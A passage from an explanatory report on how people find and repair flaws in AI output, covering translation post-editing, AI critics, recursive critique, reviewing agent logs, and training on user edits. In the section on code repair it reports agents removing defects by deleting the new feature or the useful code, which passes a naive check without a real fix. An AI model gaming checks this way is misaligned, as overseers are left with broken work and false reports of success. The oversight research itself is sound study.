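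Some omissions are visible in the translation itself, as in one of Koponen and Salmi's sentences. In the English article, a researcher found that even when people get unlimited cheap or free calls, the number and length of their calls don't increase much. The Finnish draft meant roughly "even when people are called, does not increase significantly". Any reader could see that the second half lacked a subject, but none of the 12 students worked out what it was. The first half also omitted the free calls, but "people are called" looked normal and no student changed it.

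Editors can also miss errors that are detectable from the translation alone. Another of the seven faulty segments mentions "the profile of the player", where the French *lecteur* means a reader. The same sentence later mentions readers, so the expert could have found this mistake without knowing French.

Omissions were rare in Nitzke's experiment. When translators worked without the original, they left out information about 0.16 times per text, compared with 1.95 cases of wrong information.

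One remedy for omissions that leave no trace is to bring in people who know only the source language. MonoTrans2 combines machine translation with one group of people who know only the source language and another who know only the target language. *The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario* (Hu, Resnik and colleagues, 2011) applied the system to emergency text messages in Haitian Creole. In an experiment with children's books, Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) asked two bilingual evaluators to rate the translations. The share of sentences that both evaluators gave full marks for fluency and accuracy rose from 10 percent for Google Translate's drafts to 68 percent for MonoTrans2.

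### When the drafts became fluent

Most of the drafts in these experiments came from statistical translation systems. These systems divide a sentence into short phrases, find likely translations for each, and join them. The joins were often noticeable, which helped editors spot mistakes. In 2016 Google introduced neural translation, in which a single neural network generates the whole sentence. The translations were more accurate and much more fluent.

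*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compares how well students corrected statistical and neural machine translations. In 2014, a group of Japanese students had edited Google's statistical translation of an English text about Steve Jobs. Yamada gave a new group Google's neural translation of the same text and counted the major errors that remained after editing.

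| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Share corrected, on average | 78% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

Students given the neural draft corrected 68 percent of its errors, compared with 78 percent for the group given the other draft, but their finished translations had fewer than half as many errors. The difference in correction rates may be chance, since Yamada reports that it was not significant. The study also compared two different groups of students on a single text. The students were majoring in English and had the original beside the draft, so they were not limited to repairing the draft.

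Two sentences caused more than half of the errors that remained in the neural version. In one, Apple's chief executive, Gil Amelio, "turned to" the company NeXT for a new operating system. In the Japanese draft, he moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese read naturally and the students edited this sentence less than average, so most of them probably didn't notice the mistake.

The other sentence credits Jobs as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the draft he "became a member" as an executive producer. Students edited this sentence more than average, so many seem to have noticed an error. Some wrote that he had invested money. He did invest in the company, but that isn't what the English sentence means. The correction rate was therefore low mainly because students often missed the error in the first sentence and often fixed the second one incorrectly.

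These were also the two worst sentences in 2014. The neural system had removed many errors that students could fix but left some of the hardest. This would lower the share of errors students corrected even if the new students were as skilled as the old ones.

Yamada's explanation is that neural systems make the same kinds of mistakes as students. Distorted meaning was the most common error both in the students' own translations from scratch and in the neural draft. A student who would misread "turned to" is unlikely to notice that a machine has misread it. Yamada concludes that editing neural translations takes almost the same competence as translating.

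If so, people who can't read the original should find neural drafts hard to correct, since the remaining errors will often look correct. But none of the editing experiments described here gave neural drafts to such people. People given neural drafts might still produce better translations than Koehn's students did, because they would start with better drafts.

### Trust in fluent but wrong translations

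Readers tend to judge a translation by how well it reads. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five machine translations, each followed by a human translation of the same passage, and asked how much they trusted the system. Some participants saw a good fourth machine translation, others a clumsy one, and the rest one that was fluent but misleading.

Average trust fell from 3.5 to 2.3 points among those who saw the clumsy translation. It hardly changed among those who saw the misleading one, even after they read the human version. However, Martindale and Carpuat used only one example of each kind, and didn't check whether participants noticed that the misleading translation differed in meaning from the human one.

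Such mistakes can do serious harm. Martindale and Carpuat cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in October 2017 because Facebook had translated "good morning" as "attack them".

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, described in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, at a language museum in Washington, D.C. They asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors read her Spanish messages about where she had been, each with an English translation. They rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and then chose which of two pictures matched the message.

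Some translations were clumsy, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a stringed instrument in a display case. Others read well but had the wrong meaning. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", so it seemed to describe a picture of handwritten notes on a wall.

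The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed both clumsy translations and those with the wrong meaning. The 353 with some Spanish rated only the clumsy ones lower than correct translations. The 63 with no Spanish didn't reliably notice either kind of error, although English speakers in an earlier check could spot the clumsy ones from the English alone. Visitors without good Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when a translation was misleading, but were about as confident as when it was correct. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish often relied on the translations because they had no way to judge them, not because they thought the translations were right.

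The visitors probably found errors harder to notice than an editor would. Each message was a single short sentence, so they couldn't compare it with the rest of a document as Koehn's students could. The researchers had also made up the errors, and nobody had to repair them. Even so, the result for people who knew some Spanish suggests that a little knowledge of the source language is not enough to detect a fluent mistake.

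### Subject experts and translators

When a translation is fluent, an expert on the subject may still recognize that a technical term is wrong. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared 16 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, with a group of four translators and linguists. Both groups edited neural translations, from English into French, of the titles and abstracts of research papers in that field. For 24 abstracts that both groups had edited, Minder and colleagues recorded what happened to each fault in the draft. If a change to a faulty passage counts as finding the fault, their figures give these rates:

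| | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Detection rate (d) | 81% | 63% |
| Repair rate (r) | 89% | 85% |
| Correction rate (c) | 72% | 54% |
| Faults the editors added (n) | 33 | 26 |
| Residual errors | 131 | 190 |

The two groups repaired the faults they found about equally well. The experts did better mostly because they found more faults. They left 1.6 terminology errors per text, compared with the translators' 2.6, which suggests that they recognized wrong terms that the translators accepted.

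The comparison exaggerates what subject knowledge alone can do. Minder and colleagues encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers, so some of them already knew what the French text should mean. The other group had only four people, so one weak editor could have lowered its score considerably. Both groups could also read the English, so they were doing ordinary editing.

The experts were less careful than the translators about conveying the whole meaning of the English. Omissions were among the five most common errors in the experts' finished texts, but not in the translators'. The experts could have found these gaps by comparing the French with the English line by line, but Schwartz's editor couldn't have checked the translation of the French paper that way.

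## Supervision experiments in which an AI helps find the flaw

Schwartz's editor could easily have added the missing clause to the translation of the French paper if someone had pointed it out. In many of the other experiments, too, people had more trouble finding flaws than fixing them. If an AI could find the flaws, people might be able to correct much more.

Suppose the van program leaves out some streets and its user can't tell why. An AI *critic*, a model that looks for flaws in an output, reports that line 31 drops every street whose name contains an apostrophe. She can check this one claim without searching all 60 lines or understanding how the program finds short routes. She looks through the week's routes for O'Connell Street and the other streets with apostrophes, and finds none of them.

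Critics also report flaws that don't exist. Suppose a draft has 10 flaws and a person working alone would find and fix 3, leaving 7. A critic reports 7 of the 10, plus 5 that don't exist. The person accepts and fixes 6 of the real flaws, which doubles her detection rate d to 0.6. But she also accepts 2 of the false reports and breaks two things that were right (n = 2). The draft now has 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 flaws, only one fewer than if she had worked alone.

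### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from exams in many subjects, and others were about stories that the participants didn't have time to read in full. People who could question the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. Participants only had to choose an answer, so the experiment measured judgment rather than the ability to locate or repair a flaw.

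Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this success. On the exam questions, people who had a longer exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly than those who sent it one message or none. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. If a chatbot is right on 60 questions in 100 and a person knows the answers to 10 of the other 40, this strategy gets 70 right without the person finding a mistake in the chatbot's reasoning. The strategy stops working as chatbots improve, because people know fewer things that the chatbots don't.

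The researchers then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer from memory. Each person got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants first guessed alone and got 55 percent right, where chance would give 50 percent. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again.

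The participants' final answers were right 71 percent of the time. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so they failed the draft test. According to the reported figures, the model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants answered 72 of those correctly. But they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 that the model had right.

Participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them in only 40 of the 72 successes. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers first asked it. The other 12 were mostly luck or slips.

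Half the participants first read two arguments by a model, one for each answer. They got 73 percent right, compared with 69 percent for the others. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, presumably because readers had seen a case against its answer. However, they gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers than the other group did. In a second study in the same paper, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

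### Critiques that point at a flaw

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested more specific help by training a model to write critiques of summaries and showing them to people looking for flaws. People with the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. Participants had to describe what was wrong, so the experiment measured both finding and locating flaws.

The researchers also compared how well their models could generate good answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and write critiques explaining what is wrong with the bad ones. The results suggested that the models could sometimes tell that an answer was bad without being able to explain why. This limits how much a critic can help. A person can check a critique, but if the model only gives an answer a low score, she has to trust the score or search for the flaw herself.

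OpenAI researchers extended the method to computer programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They trained a critic called CriticGPT and compared it with the contractors who provided feedback for training ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the programs, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

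CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called /safedir. The program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that someone could get around this by giving another folder a name that starts the same way. A reader who would never have thought of this can confirm it in seconds, since "/safedir-private/passwords" also begins with "/safedir".

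Some of the bugs were natural mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier reviewer had noticed. Contractors planted the others in ChatGPT's code, and the researchers asked them to check that a critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were harder to find than the natural ones because the contractors had designed them to be, whereas in the Auckland programming course planted bugs were easier to fix than natural ones.

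CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On programs with natural bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to a contractor's 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did poorly mainly because their reviews were short, but also because they had gaps in their knowledge and the bugs were difficult.

But CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors did. Critiques that made more points were more likely to catch a real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. These teams of contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, so the contractors helped mainly by filtering its comments.

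The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about programming. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6 percent of these answers. The critic probably helped, but it had also selected the answers most likely to have problems, and a persuasive critique may have led some contractors to mark down good answers.

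The programs in the experiment were short, and nobody repaired any code. The researchers didn't test bugs spread over many lines, which would be harder for a critic to point to and for a person to check.

People can confirm some critiques much more easily than others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged flaws that AI reviewers had reported in papers from *Nature* and related journals. One AI reviewer spotted an impossible heart rate that resulted from numbers being listed in the wrong order. Another found that a paper described a device as both having and lacking a protective layer. A careful reader can confirm either flaw by looking at the passages.

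Another AI reviewer apparently criticized a method for being no more accurate than existing ones. A scientist replied that the goal may have been to nearly match their accuracy with less computing. A reader outside the field could easily have accepted the AI's criticism.

How a tool presents possible flaws may also matter. In a controlled study for *ExCritique* (2026), participants identified more faulty AI-written explanations with a visual tool than with a simpler one, even though they had little time.

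### Critiques of critiques

A person who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge a model's critique of it. If she can't judge the critique either, a second model could critique it, and so on. Managers do something similar when they question an assessment instead of repeating the work behind it.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 annotators who had bachelor's degrees. The tasks were the hardest multiple-choice questions from Chinese high-school mathematics exams and reading questions from an exam for university students of English. The AI did better than the annotators on both. At the first level, an annotator saw two of the AI's answers, with the reasoning behind them, and then gave their own answer. At the second level, the annotator also saw two of the AI's critiques of those answers, and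 at the third level, two of its critiques of the critiques.

The table shows how often the final answer was right at each stage, for a smaller and a larger version of the AI.

| | Math, smaller AI | Math, larger AI | English, smaller AI | English, larger AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering alone | 44% | 44% | 34% | 34% |
| AI answering | 46% | 63% | 52% | 66% |
| People judging the answers | 53% | 69% | 59% | 67% |
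| AI judging the answers | 48% | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| People judging the critiques | 56% | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| AI judging the critiques | 51% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| People judging the critiques of critiques | 55% | 66% | 64% | 72% |

In 10 of 12 comparisons, people improved on the AI's result from the previous stage, even though the AI was better than they were at answering the questions. But the third level helped little further, and in three of the four settings people did worse there than at the second level.

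The gains were at most 8.6 percentage points. The percentages suggest that each setting had 64 questions, so one question was worth about 1.6 points and any single gain could be due to chance. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one column.

It is also unclear how much the critiques themselves helped. In an earlier experiment, people criticized other people's answers to easier math questions. Accuracy rose from 66 percent for a single answer to 94 percent after three levels of critique. But three levels require about seven times the work of one answer, and a majority vote among seven answers was right 86 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues didn't report a vote like this for the people who judged the AI's work.

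Every "critique" in this study included a new answer to the question. The experiments measured whether people ended up with the right answer, not whether they found the mistake or could repair the reasoning behind it.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A person can correctly judge that an output is wrong while misidentifying the flaw. Suppose the van program leaves out half the streets because it reads only the first page of the address file. A reader says the program is faulty because its loop counts from 0 instead of 1. Her verdict is right, and she would get full marks in an experiment that tested only whether she could tell if the program worked. But if she changes the 0 to a 1, the program still leaves out half the streets and now also fails to print Monday's routes.

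*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that experiments on scalable oversight have paid too little attention to whether judges who reject a bad answer have found the real problem with it. If they haven't, their success may not carry over to harder questions. The paper presents a collection of solutions and arguments in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, in which experts marked the flaws. For some of the science questions, experts rewrote the flawed solutions to fool a non-expert with internet access.

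They measured how many flawed items each judge rejected and how often the judge identified the flaw that the experts had marked. The table gives some results for human experts and for two OpenAI models of the time.

| Judge | Material | Flawed items rejected | Flaw identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Arguments about programs | 92% | 60% |
| Lawyer | Sentences about US law | 82% | 59% |
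| Three clinicians, by majority | Sentences about surgery | 90% | 85% |
| Clinician | Answers to hard medical questions | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Science solutions | 75% | 41% |
| o3-mini | Science solutions | 96% | 62% |

Programmers therefore did not identify the marked flaw in about a third of the flawed arguments about programs that they rejected. Some of these were probably not mistakes, because an argument can have more than one flaw, and two experts may describe the same flaw differently. The researchers also used an AI model to decide whether two descriptions matched.

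The o3-mini model rejected nearly all the flawed science solutions, but also nearly half of the correct ones. A judge that rejected everything would catch every flawed solution without understanding any of them. A judge that rejects many correct solutions is unhelpful to a person making corrections, who would spend much of her time looking for flaws that aren't there.

The hardest arguments were those that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. Experts identified the marked flaw in only 26 percent of these, since there was no wrong conclusion to prompt them to look for a mistake.

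An updated version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), added newer models. On the hard medical questions, the best of them identified the flaw in 80 percent of the wrong answers, compared with the clinician's 34 percent. On the science solutions, the best model identified the first error 69 percent of the time, and a model that was also given the correct solution identified it 79 percent of the time. A correct version had also helped people proofread essays. When no correct version is available, a critic that identifies the flaw can partly substitute for one.

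### Checking an agent that uses a computer

AI agents can now search the web, fill in forms and write code with little supervision. Someone who checks an agent's work has to review a long record of its actions as well as its final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people do this in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had used or knew about AI agents.

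In the first study, participants supervised an agent as it worked and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. In this tiny sample of six participants, three noticed the flaw, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

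The second and third studies measured only how well participants judged the agent's work, although participants also had to explain their verdicts. In the second, participants saw finished tasks with one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. The tasks also differed between the three summaries, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

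The third study compared the agent's ordinary record with an improved display that linked a checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant used each display to judge four answers, two of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

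The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improved display did better only because participants using the ordinary record also rejected two correct answers. It made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

One possible reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers made the checklists by hand but deliberately followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark beside it. Participants could also look things up online, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the displays. People would have less time for this at work, and they couldn't do a repair-only task themselves.

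### When an AI makes the repair

A person can also find the flaw and leave the repair to an AI. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people reviewed AI-written descriptions of videos and explained what was wrong, and a model used their comments to write the final description. The comments had to be accurate, cover every error, and explain how to fix each one, so they served as instructions for the repair as well as criticism.

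Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested how much better AI agents repair code when a commercial checking program finds the flaws. No people took part in the repairs. The agents worked on 25 proposed changes to open-source programs, in which the researchers had planted 31 defects. Many defects broke a project rule that the agent couldn't see from the code, such as a rule that every new command must come with a test. Each agent worked either alone or with the checking program's reports, which gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the new code.

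Three models from Anthropic attempted the repairs, five times for each change. The table shows the share of attempts that fixed every defect, produced code that compiled, and kept the feature the change was meant to add.

| Model | Alone | With the checker's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% |

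Working alone, the models fixed defects that were visible in the code in 44 of 45 attempts, but fixed defects that broke a rule about the project's structure or procedures in only 37 of 135. With the checker's reports, they fixed the rule-breaking defects in 121 of 135 attempts, a count made before Wynter checked whether the code compiled. The models could repair most of these defects once told what they were and where to find them.

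The comparison favors the checker, which Wynter's company develops and sells. The checker detected all 31 planted defects, so the experiment shows what agents can do with help from a nearly perfect checker. The agents with reports also had different instructions and could make a second attempt.

Comments from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that reviewed the changes, made no significant difference to the agents' repair rates. The small model's rate rose from 28 to 40 percent and the medium model's fell from 47 to 46 percent, again measured before the compilation check. Copilot reviewed the code for general good practice, whereas most of the defects broke project-specific rules.

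#### Deleting the flaw

Agents sometimes removed a defect by deleting the new feature that contained it. Working alone, the largest model did this in 44 of 125 attempts. A test that checked only whether the defect was gone would have put its success rate at 80 percent, but it properly repaired the defect in only 45 percent of attempts. Similarly, the Finnish students deleted "quite a" from a mistranslated phrase instead of working out what it meant.

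Having the checker warn whenever an agent deleted a new file largely stopped agents from deleting features. The largest model deleted features in 17 attempts without the warning and in none with it. But the warning didn't cover deletions within a file, and some agents satisfied a rule by removing the part of the code that did the useful work.

Agents working alone also edited code that had no defect. Five of the proposed changes were sound, but when asked to review them and fix any problems, the agents edited the code in 66 of 75 attempts. With the checker, which reported nothing, they edited none of the five.

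Reports can also make an agent less thorough. One change broke four parts of a program in the same way, but the checker reported only one. In four of five attempts, the smallest model fixed only that one, though it had fixed all four every time when working alone. People may make the same mistake if they treat a critic's list as complete.

#### Suggested edits to legal summaries

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a tool that suggests improvements to a summary and leaves the editing to a person. A deposition is a record of a witness's sworn testimony before a trial. The depositions in the tool's test collection average about 3,760 lines, so checking a summary against one by hand takes a long time.

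The tool uses a language model to extract important facts from the deposition, each with its page and line numbers. It then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary. This could help a lawyer fix omissions, because they can read the cited lines for a fact marked missing, decide whether it matters and add it if it does.

The tool also checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the cited passage gives the amount without mentioning life insurance. The tool marks the citation as insufficient, and the lawyer still has to find out whether the policy was for life insurance.

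Farzi and colleagues present a prototype but report no experiment with users, so it is unknown whether lawyers make better corrections with it, or whether they accept its suggestions too readily.

### What is left for the person

When an AI both finds and repairs flaws, the person doesn't have to search the draft or write the fix, but she still has to decide whether each reported flaw is real. The contractors working with CriticGPT did this when they deleted its false alarms. If the person can't judge a report, she can ask for a test that would show the flaw, such as an address that the van program wrongly leaves out.

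She also has to check the AI's repair, as she would her own. If the AI says it has fixed the streets with apostrophes in their names, the user of the van program should check that those streets now appear and that the others are still there.

Some decisions are the user's to make because they depend on what she wants. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants who noticed disagreed about whether the agent should use the average, highest or weekend price. Residents of Washington State also paid less, and the agent had assumed that the family lived elsewhere. A critic can point out this assumption, but only the user knows where her family lives and when they would visit. She can correct such flaws without being able to do the agent's work.

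Finally, after dealing with the critic's reports, the reviewer has to decide how far to trust that the critic found every flaw. None of the experiments shows that people are good at estimating how many flaws are left.

### Shared blind spots

A critic adds little if it misses the same flaws as the AI that wrote the draft. Suppose an AI misses 20 percent of the flaws in its own work, and a second AI checking the same work also misses 20 percent. If they miss flaws independently, only 4 percent will be missed by both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20 percent will still be missed, and the person may be more confident because two systems found nothing else. Some overlap is likely because language models learn from much of the same text, and it should be largest when a model checks its own work.

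The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which Wen and colleagues had models criticize their own answers. They chose questions that a model answered correctly at least once in ten tries but less than 70 percent of the time. When shown one right and one wrong answer, Google's Gemma 2 gave the right answer 42 percent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so 56 percent of the time. When both answers were wrong, Gemma gave the right answer 14 percent of the time and Qwen 1 percent. Further levels of critique didn't help.

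Two wrong answers are more likely on harder questions, so some of this drop is expected. But each model had answered every question here correctly at least once. Seeing its own wrong answers probably made it more likely to repeat them.

The researchers' experiment with people left out questions that the AI always answered wrongly. On those questions, annotators would have seen two wrong answers, followed by critiques from a model that had never produced the right one, and they might have done much worse.

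The tests of CriticGPT also provide little evidence about blind spots that people and the critic share. People had planted some of the bugs, and a person had already noticed the natural ones, so the tests could not include natural bugs that everyone had missed. In ordinary use, those are the bugs most likely to survive a review by both a person and a critic.

A critic is more likely to catch the author's errors if it has information that the author lacked. The coding agents improved greatly when a checker told them about a project's rules, but not when another AI gave them general advice. In the study of the computer-using agent, the checklists relied on the agent's own account and didn't help people catch more wrong answers. The tool for legal summaries checks each summary against the deposition, but the prototype uses one Anthropic model to write the summary and another to check it. If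 both misread a passage in the same way, the lawyer will see no warning.

People share some blind spots with AIs. The Japanese students who corrected machine translations tended to misunderstand the same English phrases as the machine. An AI critic with different blind spots would be especially useful to them, but one that also misread "turned to" would make the mistranslation look more trustworthy.

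None of these experiments measured how often critics from different developers miss the same flaws. To find out, researchers would need drafts whose flaws they could identify without the critics or the people being tested, for example by running a program on many inputs or waiting to see whether a prediction comes true.

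## How corrections become a training signal

When the user of the van program changes the 7 to a 6, she fixes one program. If the AI's developers keep both the draft and her edited version, they can train the model on the pair so that it makes fewer such mistakes in other programs. What the model learns depends on how the developers use the edit.

### Three uses of one edit

Let x be her request, y the AI's draft and ȳ the edited program. The probability that the model answers x with y is π(y | x), and training changes these probabilities. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on the same edit.

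The simplest is to imitate the edited text. The developers adjust the model to make

log π(ȳ | x)

as large as possible, averaged over all the edits they have collected. This raises the probability of the whole edited program, including the 59 lines she didn't touch. If the search for short routes is poor, the model becomes more likely to write the same poor search again. Imitation therefore assumes that the edited text is good enough to copy.

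The developers can also treat the edit as a comparison that ȳ won and y lost. A common method for this, direct preference optimization (DPO), maximizes

log σ( β log [π(ȳ | x) / π₀(ȳ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ).

π₀ is the model before training, so each fraction measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the new model stays to the old one. The expression grows when ȳ becomes more likely relative to y. The two programs are identical up to the 7, so that part cancels out, and most of what follows nearly cancels too. The model therefore learns mainly from the character she changed. This method assumes only that the edited program is better than the draft.

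The last option is to treat the size of the edit as a cost. Let c be the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn y into ȳ. The developers train a second model, f, to predict the cost of a draft by making the squared error (f(x, y) − c)² as small as possible. They then train the first model to write drafts for which

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

is low on average. The second term again keeps the model close to where it started. This method assumes that worse drafts need larger edits. The van program is a counterexample, because it crashed and yet needed only one new character. Rewording its comments would have cost far more.

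The three methods also differ in how they treat a draft that the user leaves unchanged. Imitation makes the draft more likely, and the cost method gives it a perfect score. In DPO, y and ȳ are then identical, so the expression stays the same however the model is adjusted, and the model learns nothing. This difference matters when people miss flaws. If the user's detection rate is 0.6, imitation and the cost method treat the other 40 percent of flaws as acceptable.

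### Good edits that make bad examples

A correct edit can still be a bad training example. Suppose an AI drafts a hospital note and the doctor adds a blood test result that the AI never received. The edit improves the note, but a model trained to write such notes without seeing the test results will have to make them up.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI had drafted the notes. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one edit that the AI's input doesn't support.

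The researchers could not release real edits, so they tested the effect with simulated ones. They had GPT-5.5 edit AI-written summaries of hospital stays to match the content and style of what clinicians had written about the same patients. They trained three small models to imitate the edited summaries. The models covered more of what clinicians considered important but also made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

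Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to find the edits that the patient's earlier records did not support, and undid them before training. Models trained on the remaining edits kept much of their improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

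These clinicians could have written the notes themselves, but the problem arises whenever an editor knows something the model cannot find out. People doing repair-only tasks often contribute such knowledge. For example, the van's user may know that a bridge is closed this week. If she reroutes the van around it, the model should not learn to keep avoiding the bridge after it reopens.

### The cap on imitation

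A model that imitated a person perfectly would make her mistakes as often as she does. If she writes correct programs 5 times in 100, so would the model, and training on more of her demonstrations would only make it imitate her more closely.

Her corrected drafts are better training material. In the earlier draft test example, an AI's drafts were right 60% of the time before she corrected them and 70% after. A model that imitated the corrected drafts perfectly would be right 70% of the time. She could then correct the new model's drafts to raise the figure again, and keep repeating this for as long as she could still improve them.

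Imitation has another weakness, even when the demonstrator is excellent. Suppose an expert shows a model how to steer a racing kart. The expert stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings never show how to get back from the edge. Once the model drifts there, it has no example to follow and may make one mistake after another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how fast such mistakes can add up in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the model chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the model would make about Tε mistakes on average. But after one mistake it may get every later step wrong, so the average can be as high as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, there is about a 10 percent chance of a first mistake,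 which can spoil up to 100 steps, so the average is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Their remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has four steps:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and return to step 2.

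The mistakes then add about uTε to the total loss, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the added loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which karts can fall off a track floating in space. With plain imitation, the model did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the model almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never did after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, models trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one and so never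 showed how to get free.

In DAgger, as in correction, the expert responds to what the model did, but the expert has to supply the right action every time. Someone who can see that the kart is about to fall but doesn't know how far to turn the wheel can't do that.

Changing how people give corrections can reduce the skill they need. People often correct a robot arm by steering it by remote control, which is difficult for non-experts. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe a robot model that first chooses a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then works out the precise movement. A person still has to know which way the arm should go, but can replace the phrase with "move arm left" and leave the movement to the robot. After training on these corrections, the model performed 50 percent better than a leading method that learns from remote-control corrections.

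### Learning from slight improvements

Coactive learning, the model of correction by Shivaswamy and Joachims from the start of this report, does not require the right answer. In each round t, the system receives a request x_t and presents a result y_t. The user returns a version ȳ_t that should be somewhat better.

As before, U stands for how useful a result is to her, y\*_t for the best possible result, and α for the share of the remaining gap that a correction should close. Her feedback is *α-informative* if

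U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α (U(x_t, y\*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) − ξ_t.

The last term, ξ_t, is how far the correction in round t falls short of this standard. It is zero if the correction meets the standard and larger if the correction makes the result worse.

#### The preference perceptron

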